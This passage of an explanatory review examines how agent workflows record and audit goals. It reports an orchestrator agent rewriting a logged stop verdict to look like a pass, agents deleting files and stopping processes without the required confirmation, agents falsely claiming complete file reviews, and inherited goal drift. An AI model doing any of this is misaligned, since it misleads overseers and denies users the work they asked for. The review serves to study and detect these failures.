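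The 4.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents changed the goal. It includes harmless changes by other software and leaves out unapproved work that the orchestrator had turned into tasks.

The executors also did things that a file check wouldn't flag. In one feature, they deleted temporary folders without the confirmation the workflow requires, stopped two of their own processes, and read the instructions for another task. In several features, they wrote files outside the folder the check covers. Abdo and Brom give these as examples. They didn't classify all 154 departures from plan in the logs, so they have no rate for these kinds of actions.

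Executors were supposed to write problems down without fixing them, and this rule produced 430 entries. In one book, executors noted in four separate tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The orchestrator copied each note into the log, but nobody acted on the notes until Abdo and Brom read the chapter themselves.

### Log entries that hid a problem

When the check flagged the reversal of the book's figures, the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change the verdict to "yes, continued". The script targeted the wrong row, so the original entry remained. The orchestrator checked the next block four minutes later in the same round, with no message from the users in between.

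The agent had a reasonable case for continuing, since the users had ordered the reversal, and it could have recorded this reason in a second entry. If the script had worked, an auditor reading the log would have seen an ordinary pass and no sign that the stop rule had applied.

Abdo and Brom could reconstruct the attempt because they had a transcript of that session. Four of the seven projects have no such transcript, so if an orchestrator rewrote a verdict in one of them, Abdo and Brom might have no way to find out.

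On at least three occasions, the orchestrator changed the baseline inventory so that it included changes made outside any task:

- It created a file at the users' request and added it to the baseline.
- It moved files out of the folder on the users' order and took a new baseline.
- The sync program sent a whole folder to the trash, and the orchestrator restored the files and took a new baseline.

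Each of these has an innocent explanation. But later checks compare the folder only with the new baseline, so they would also miss an unapproved change already included in it. A team can prevent this by keeping the old inventory and logging every difference between it and the new one.

The orchestrator also recorded some undeclared changes as clean. In the video-analysis project, it reran parts of the program outside any task and moved files that a set of tests had left behind. In two rounds it deleted sync files without asking, and it flagged this in only one. In other cases the users had authorised the change but no task covered it. Abdo and Brom read all 247 entries but give these cases as examples and don't count them, because a single coder can't settle whether an authorised change should count as undeclared.

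The check missed one change, which the users made online to a chapter while an executor was working on it, because the chapter was already on that task's list of permitted files.

Manji found a similar fault at his company, where a script that merged code had recorded failed checks as passing. He detected it by rechecking whether each merge had an approval and a passing check beforehand, using GitHub's own records, which the script couldn't change by misreporting a result. Abdo and Brom can't repeat their block checks this way, because they saved inventories only for whole rounds. For one of the books, they could have recomputed each round's result from the inventories and Git, but didn't.

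### What the reviewer found before the work began

The reviewing agent's 111 surviving reports come from four projects and cover 20 documents. They contain 75 findings serious enough to block approval. For 15 of the 20 documents, the first review included at least one such finding.

Many of these findings concern vague acceptance criteria or technical claims without evidence. Others concern the goal itself:

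| Defect | Times the reviewer cited it |
|---|---|
| The specification left out something the user had decided | 8 |
| The specification made a decision of its own | 6 |
| A task left a decision to the executor | 5 |

A goal can lose or gain a requirement in these places before anyone changes a file, and comparing files with tasks wouldn't catch the change. But nobody checked whether the findings were correct or how many defects the reviewer missed.

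The reviewer was also less independent than intended. It was supposed to receive only the document's location and stage, so that it would judge the document afresh. But in 39 of the 81 surviving prompts, the orchestrator added its own text, including claims that it had already fixed earlier problems.

### How much weight the study can bear

The study has no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the executors kept to their files because the tasks listed them or would have done so anyway.

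Abdo and Brom studied a workflow that they had designed and that only they used. Under their direction, Claude Code classified the cases from logs it had written itself, and no second person checked the classifications. Separate agent sessions later reviewed the manuscript and improved it by finding claims that the data didn't support. They found that the original analysis had misread the figures case, one of the most important in the paper.

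The unfavourable findings are more convincing than the favourable ones. A workflow's designers have little reason to invent an attempt to rewrite its log, and they could check the attempt against a transcript and Git. The finding that executors stayed within their assigned files depends largely on checks that the orchestrator itself ran and recorded.

Nine features from one pair of users also can't represent a practice that Agarwal and colleagues found traces of in 73,030 public repositories.

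### Remedies nobody has tested

Abdo and Brom propose several changes to the workflow but haven't tried any of them.

| Proposed change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| When the user asks for something mid-round, create an extra task for the user to approve, and have the check expect it | Legitimate requests that look like undeclared changes |
| List the outside programs that write to the folder, and compare hashes of the files' contents | Alarms from the sync program |
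| Have ordinary software run the check, save an inventory after every block and enforce the stop | An orchestrator that excuses or rewrites a result |
| Require approval for any task added during execution | The four tasks about the book's figures |
| Have software write the reviewer's prompt | An orchestrator that influences the reviewer |

Comparing hashes would probably have shown that the two scripts with new modification times but unchanged sizes had the same contents as before. It wouldn't have helped with the temporary files, which were new, so the list of outside programs would have to cover those.

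The approval rule is probably the most valuable for detecting a changed goal. The software would have to ask about the exact tasks and accept only a clear answer. The same mistake could happen again if the orchestrator could still decide whether an ambiguous reply meant yes.

### Abenhaïm's frozen specification

Abdo and Brom let the task list change while agents worked from it. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a project in which the specification stayed fixed once coding began.

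He wanted to change his own coding tool, a program of 717,725 lines. Closing a panel in the tool used to end the AI request running inside it. He wanted the request to continue, and the panel to pick up the live text again when the user reopened it. He explained this in one plain-language prompt, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the specification. The work then had three parts:

1. In 14 refinement cycles, new sessions of the agent compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The last cycle found nothing to correct, so Abenhaïm froze the specification.
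2. The agent wrote the code in three segments, and a further session fixed errors that the compiler and tests had found.
3. In 17 verification cycles, new sessions compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. He stopped when two cycles in a row had found nothing.

The agent corrected about 201 defects before anyone ran the code. Abenhaïm reports that the program worked as specified on the first attempt and in roughly thirty later sessions. The project took three days and cost $2,430, and no person reviewed the code.

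The total is approximate because he lost the lists of corrections for five refinement cycles and estimated five corrections for each. The number of corrections didn't fall steadily. There were two in the fifth verification cycle, 13 in the eighth, and ten in the fifteenth, just before the two cycles with none. A single cycle with few findings is therefore weak evidence that little remains to fix.

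The verification cycles suggest that repeated comparison with a fixed text can bring code into line with it, but they can't show that the text matches what the user wanted. The agent wrote the specification, Abenhaïm only skimmed it, and the agent then revised it over and over. If one of those revisions had added an unwanted feature, the verification cycles would have helped ensure that the code included it.

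The planned work grew from 110 files to 160 during refinement, as the agent found more parts of the program that the change would affect. The added files may all have been needed, since a single request can require edits in many files and finding them in advance is part of the agent's job. An auditor would have to check whether each new file served the original request to know whether the agent had expanded the task without being asked.

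The finished change touched 189 files, at least 29 more than the specification had planned for. Abenhaïm explains that the agent touched the extra files during coding and verification. Under a rule like Abdo and Brom's, each extra file would have counted as an undeclared change, and the agent would have had to stop. Verification ended with no findings because it checked whether the code conformed to the specification, without enforcing the planned file list as a limit.

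Someone could still audit the goal, because Abenhaïm has published his original prompt, the frozen specification and more than 1,500 pages of logs. The prompt contains some exact requests, such as a stop button that appears only while the panel is closed and the request is still running. An auditor could check whether each request appears in the specification and whether anything in the specification has no basis in the prompt. Abenhaïm doesn't report making this comparison.

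His evidence comes from one task, with no comparison to another method, and his company distributes the agent. The program is closed source, so others can test the finished feature but can't repeat the work on the same code.

### When agents report on their own work

Both projects relied on agents to report what they had done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents report doing more than they did.

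Researchers gave agents five jobs that involved reviewing many files, such as checking 240 mathematical proofs or looking for security problems in a billing service. The proprietary models could take in all the material for each job at once. The files contained planted defects, and the researchers prompted the agents to explain how much they had reviewed.

A program then checked each transcript to see which files the agent had seen. The test was lenient, because a file counted as seen if the agent saw one line that appeared nowhere else. If an agent had missed any files, a language model judged whether the agent had disclosed this in its report.

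The researchers tested 12 models and ran each one 20 times per job, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs. These are the results for all 1,140 runs:

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

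Agents left the review incomplete in 67.9% of runs, and their report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. This rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one. A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program, which was true, but it had looked inside only 136 of them.

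An agent can shrink a job without changing its description, so the change may not appear in a goal record. If an agent marks the to-do item "review all 240 proofs" complete after opening one proof, the list still contains the user's original goal, apparently met. A reader would need the log of actions to see that the agent had done a much smaller job.

The false claims also hid real problems. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more, 76.8%, but their users would have known there was more to check.

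In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade agents to delegate work to other agents. Out of 600 reviews, 342 were incomplete when delegation was forbidden and 195 when it was required. Teams required to delegate were less likely to admit that they had missed files, and the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

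These rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. The researchers made the jobs demanding on purpose, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. They also had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times. Its verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of those runs, which shows that it was consistent but doesn't show that it was right.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rate may be different inside companies.

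Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, 69.3% had overstated the agent's success, often after it had done some real work. In one session, an agent updated one form, ran a successful build and reported "All changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still worked the old way.

Some errors got into the records that later sessions rely on. One agent added four items to a project's to-do list and reported that the number pending had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. After the user asked about the jump, the agent recounted and corrected the project's status file. An agent that resumed the work before the correction could have started from the wrong total.

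An auditor can use a model to look for unfaithful claims, but the results depend heavily on the instructions. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and transcripts and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of those the researchers had identified. They also built a detector on the same model that checks for the kinds of error they had catalogued. The detector found 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. The researchers caution that it may share some errors with their own labels.

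An auditor short of time has reason to check claims of success first. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs.

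## Keeping the record true as requirements and work change

An accurate report of finished work is of little use if the specification behind it is out of date. Practitioners described to Agarwal and colleagues two ways in which a specification and its code come to disagree:

- In implementation drift, the agent departs from the specification while carrying it out. For example, the specification ends sessions after 30 minutes and the agent builds a limit of 60.
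- In spec decay, the specification goes out of date because someone rightly changed the work without updating it. The user later decides on 60 minutes and the agent changes the code, but the specification still has 30.

### Finding out which side is wrong

Both cases leave the same evidence, 30 in the specification and 60 in the code. A test or a reviewing agent can detect the mismatch, but neither can tell what the user wants now. A dated revision with a source usually can:

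| What the auditor finds | What is probably wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's message "Make it an hour", sent before the code changed | The specification, which has decayed |
| The same message, then a later one asking for 30 minutes again | The code, which is out of date |
| The agent's proposal of 60 minutes, with no approval | The code, because the agent had no authority to change the limit |
| No entry, and no such request in a complete set of messages | The code, though the auditor should ask the user |
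| No entry, and no surviving messages | Undecidable unless the user remembers |

Without this evidence, people in the study changed whichever side they blamed. Some saw implementation drift, blamed the model or their own instructions, and wrote more of their unstated conventions into instruction files. Others saw spec decay, blamed the specifications, and either wrote fewer of them or linked them together.

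Some participants built their own checks to catch decay, such as scheduled reviews by an agent. These were costly, and unreliable when agents ran them. One participant's verify command worked about half the time. The study didn't establish whether any of the tools keeps checking that specifications and code agree after the work is finished. A check that blocks a merge, like Grabowski's, runs only when someone proposes a change.

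Decay is hard to catch because a change can affect specifications that nobody was working on. One participant noted that a small change "might be related to 10 other features". Urgent repairs are also a problem because they change the software's behavior when, as another participant put it, "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow".

Technical detail probably makes specifications go out of date sooner. Of the specifications that contained such detail, 75% named things like classes, functions, file paths or library versions, which can change while the goal stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues suggest keeping lasting requirements separate from details that matter only for the current change.

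People also miss errors because they don't read specifications in full. Most of the tool users read only parts of them or had other agents review them. This is partly deliberate, since the problem statement, main decisions and acceptance criteria contain the user's intentions, while much of the rest is there for the agent. But if the same agent also writes the code and the tests, both may repeat any misunderstanding that the reader missed.

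When approvers read only part of a specification, the approver field is weaker evidence for an auditor, because someone may have approved a requirement without seeing it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents produce everything else, and that tools show a comparison of the old and new text whenever those criteria change.

### What an outdated file does to the next agent

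Many projects have an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which a coding agent reads at the start of every session. These files also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives an example from the Codex CLI repository, where for 24 days an instruction file contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

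To find out what agents do with an outdated file, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. In each one, the instruction file called for one convention and the existing code followed another. The file might require `print` where every module used `logging`. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file included an extra sentence, described below.

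| Result | 160 runs without the sentence | 160 runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs in which the agent reported the conflict | 81 | 160 |
| Runs in which the agent rewrote existing code to match the file | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%). Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI reported it in only two runs and made all 20 rewrites, 17 of which broke the project's original tests.

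Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The agent's software delivers the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less weight, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of the agent.

The added sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply. This works well for spec decay, the only case the experiment covered, since the file was always the one out of date. With implementation drift, the same rule could lead the next agent to treat the mistaken 60-minute limit as correct.

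A team that maintains a goal record could keep the request to list inconsistencies but change the rule for which side takes precedence. In this version, which nobody has tested, the agent would look for the latest approved revision and, if there wasn't one, ask the user.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three outdated instructions from real projects. They gave two models 22 repair tasks with the instruction left outdated, corrected or removed, for 732 runs in all.

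Whether agents used the outdated line depended mostly on whether they needed it. They ran an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs, but never went to an outdated code location that their tasks didn't require. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the instruction they had. The outdated test command caused the clearest extra work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly two more tool calls per run with it than with the correct command, an increase of about a third.

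The outdated test command could also falsely reassure. It pointed to a folder that had moved, so it ran no tests, but the agents often passed its output through another program that reported success. In 19 of the 40 runs where Sonnet had this command, Sonnet's first check of the repair tested nothing. An auditor who relies on a passing test should therefore confirm how many tests ran.

No agent corrected the outdated test command in the instruction file, even after working around it, so later agents would run into the same problem. Correcting the command worked better than deleting it. With no test command, Sonnet used as many tool calls as it did with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

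An outdated requirement is probably more dangerous than an outdated file path. An agent will usually notice that a folder is missing, but it gets no error if it builds a 30-minute limit after the user has changed the limit to 60.

### Goal drift passed from one agent to another

An agent can also pick up the wrong goal from an earlier agent's actions. The experiments on this began with the simpler question of whether an agent under pressure keeps to its own goal.

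In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, might tell the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles with arguments for profit, but no order to change its goal.

One measure of drift was the drop in the share of its budget that an agent put into suitable stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

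All four models drifted to some degree. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but only with an emphatic prompt. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, Sonnet's score under pressure was above 0.9.

In some runs, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks they already held than to buy more of them. An auditor who looks only for wrong actions would miss drift that consists of failing to act.

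Arike and colleagues suspected that agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. When they filled the first phase with one long, meaningless message, most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the instructions didn't seem to be the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

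In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over from GPT-4o mini, the model that drifted most. Sonnet then bought some unsuitable stocks, which it had never done after its own first phase.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, followed this up in March with newer models. Under direct pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave each one the history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for ten more steps:

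- Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further.
- Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it.
- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it.

In a harder test with a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

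The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first but was pressured to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may have made the right action clearer. They ran each experiment only five or ten times, and their models date from 2025, so current ones may be more resistant.

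Neither study used a task ledger, so it is an inference that an agent could inherit a changed goal from one, as the models did from a full history. A ledger is much shorter and gives the next agent fewer actions to imitate, which might weaken the effect. But an agent may take a plan in a ledger as an instruction, which might strengthen the effect.

Menon and colleagues advise people who use several agents on a long task to monitor what each one receives. A team with a ledger could have each new agent compare the plan it inherits with the user's original request before acting, and could record which model wrote the plan.

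In another test, the researchers rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. Editing a specification in place may therefore not be enough to redirect an agent in the middle of a run. Sending the agent a message about the revision as well is safer, and it gives the auditor a time from which to expect different behaviour.

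### Following requirements that properly change

In those experiments, the agent was usually supposed to resist a change. Real users often change a request for good reasons, and then the agent should follow the new request. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 measure how well current agents do this in coding projects.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks in which a user develops one feature in stages. The benchmark separates messages that add or clarify a requirement from messages that report a failure to meet an existing one. A goal record should do the same, revising the specification when the user says "connectors should move when I drag a shape" but not when the user complains that "the connector didn't move."

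The researchers ran 12 models, all in Claude Code, and counted a task as complete only if every requirement worked and everything that had worked before the task still worked.

| How the user gave the requirements | Tasks completed, all 12 models | Tasks completed, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

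Agents that received requirements in stages had several turns to work on the code, while those that received everything at once had a single session, so this doesn't mean a vague starting statement is better than a complete one.

Agents were fairly good at the newest request. On the first attempt, they built 77.3% of the requirements that contained information they couldn't have known earlier. They were much worse at keeping everything working together. Of the stages that failed, only 15.4% were fully correct after two rounds of correction. When the researchers retested requirements that had already passed, 11.4% failed a later check.

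After a revision, a team should test every requirement in force, not only the one that changed. An agent that breaks an old requirement while implementing a new one causes implementation drift, which won't show up in the goal record.

FeatureLoop only adds requirements, so it can't show what happens when a user withdraws one. *SpecPath* (2026) covers requests that replace, narrow or cancel earlier ones, so an agent can't follow every message or only the latest one. Agents met the final requirements in 78.8% of cases when they received them directly, and in an average of 78.7% when they had to work them out from four kinds of history. But the agents saw the whole history before they started coding, so they had no earlier work to undo.

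Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, introduced changes while the agent was already working. They saved the agent's history and files partway through a task, then let it continue twice from that point, once undisturbed and once after a change. The benchmark has 120 scenarios, each with nine possible moments for the change. All 17 systems did worse after a change, including the four with the highest scores:

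| System | Success without a change | Success after a change | Success in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 14.78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% |

The last column also gives credit for tasks that the agent finished before the change arrived.

These figures are weak evidence of how well agents follow a revised goal, because a revised goal is only one of the 12 kinds of change in the benchmark. Most of the others are changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a colleague editing the same code or a login expiring. In a kind closer to a revised goal, where a hidden requirement emerged during the work, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero for success in both versions, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.20%.

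The scoring is also strict. An agent can fail for not looking at the current state before its first edit after a change, even if its code is correct. In the scenarios where the change made earlier evidence outdated, no system succeeded both with and without the change. In other failures, the agent did real damage that the ordinary tests missed. In one, it removed a function that a colleague had just added, and all 39 original tests still passed.

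Huang and colleagues tried three aids with five of the systems: telling the agent that something had changed, showing it the current state, and removing the conversation from before the change. Together, the aids raised the score for success in both versions by 5.98 to 8.71 percentage points, to between 10.89% and 17.54%. Removing the old conversation added the most in four of the five systems, but the researchers always added it last, so its effect without the other two is unknown.

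A team can do something similar by restarting the agent from an up-to-date specification. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends rewriting the accepted decisions and open questions as one document that explicitly replaces earlier proposals. It also warns that the rewrite does harm when it "silently turns ambiguity into authority". If the user wrote "maybe an hour?", the new document shouldn't list 60 minutes as a settled requirement. The team should save the old conversation for the auditor before removing it from the agent's context.

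The new document can also lose a requirement by accident. A practitioner quoted in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) described a team that keeps retired requirements visible so that a changed one "does not silently disappear". If each requirement also has a permanent number, the auditor can check that every number from the old version is in the new one or marked as retired.

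### What the record costs and when a short one is enough

Written specifications take time and money. Agarwal and colleagues cite a team on Reddit that found specification-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team couldn't prove that its code had improved. This is one team's account, and it covers the whole practice of writing specifications and plans, which is much more work than adding a source and an approver to a revision.

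Correcting the agent's work takes extra tokens. In FeatureLoop, reporting failures to the agents raised the average number of tokens per run by 47.2%.

Human attention is the scarcer resource for many teams. Several tool users told Agarwal and colleagues that specifications had added to their mental load, partly because agents write long ones that are hard to read. Some tool makers found that specifications reduced their load, because they read a concise specification instead of the code. A record with more text than anyone will read gives a false sense of control, so a short list of requirements that the user has checked is better than a long, unchecked one.

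Most practitioners in the study wrote specifications selectively, commonly skipping them for small tasks, bug fixes and one-off scripts. Some decided by risk instead of size. Risk is a better guide for a goal record, because a one-line change to a payment limit can do more harm than a thousand lines of prototype code.

A small job that is easy to undo probably needs only the user's request word for word, a line for each later change linked to the message that prompted it, and a list of changed files. The fuller record is worth the effort when a run is long enough for the agent to lose the original request, when one agent hands work to another, or when a mistake would be expensive or permanent.

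An urgent repair can go ahead without a specification, but someone should add the revision afterwards. For example, if a team raises the session limit from 30 to 60 minutes to stop customers being logged out, one line with the time, the reason and the approver's name can keep the next agent from changing the limit back.
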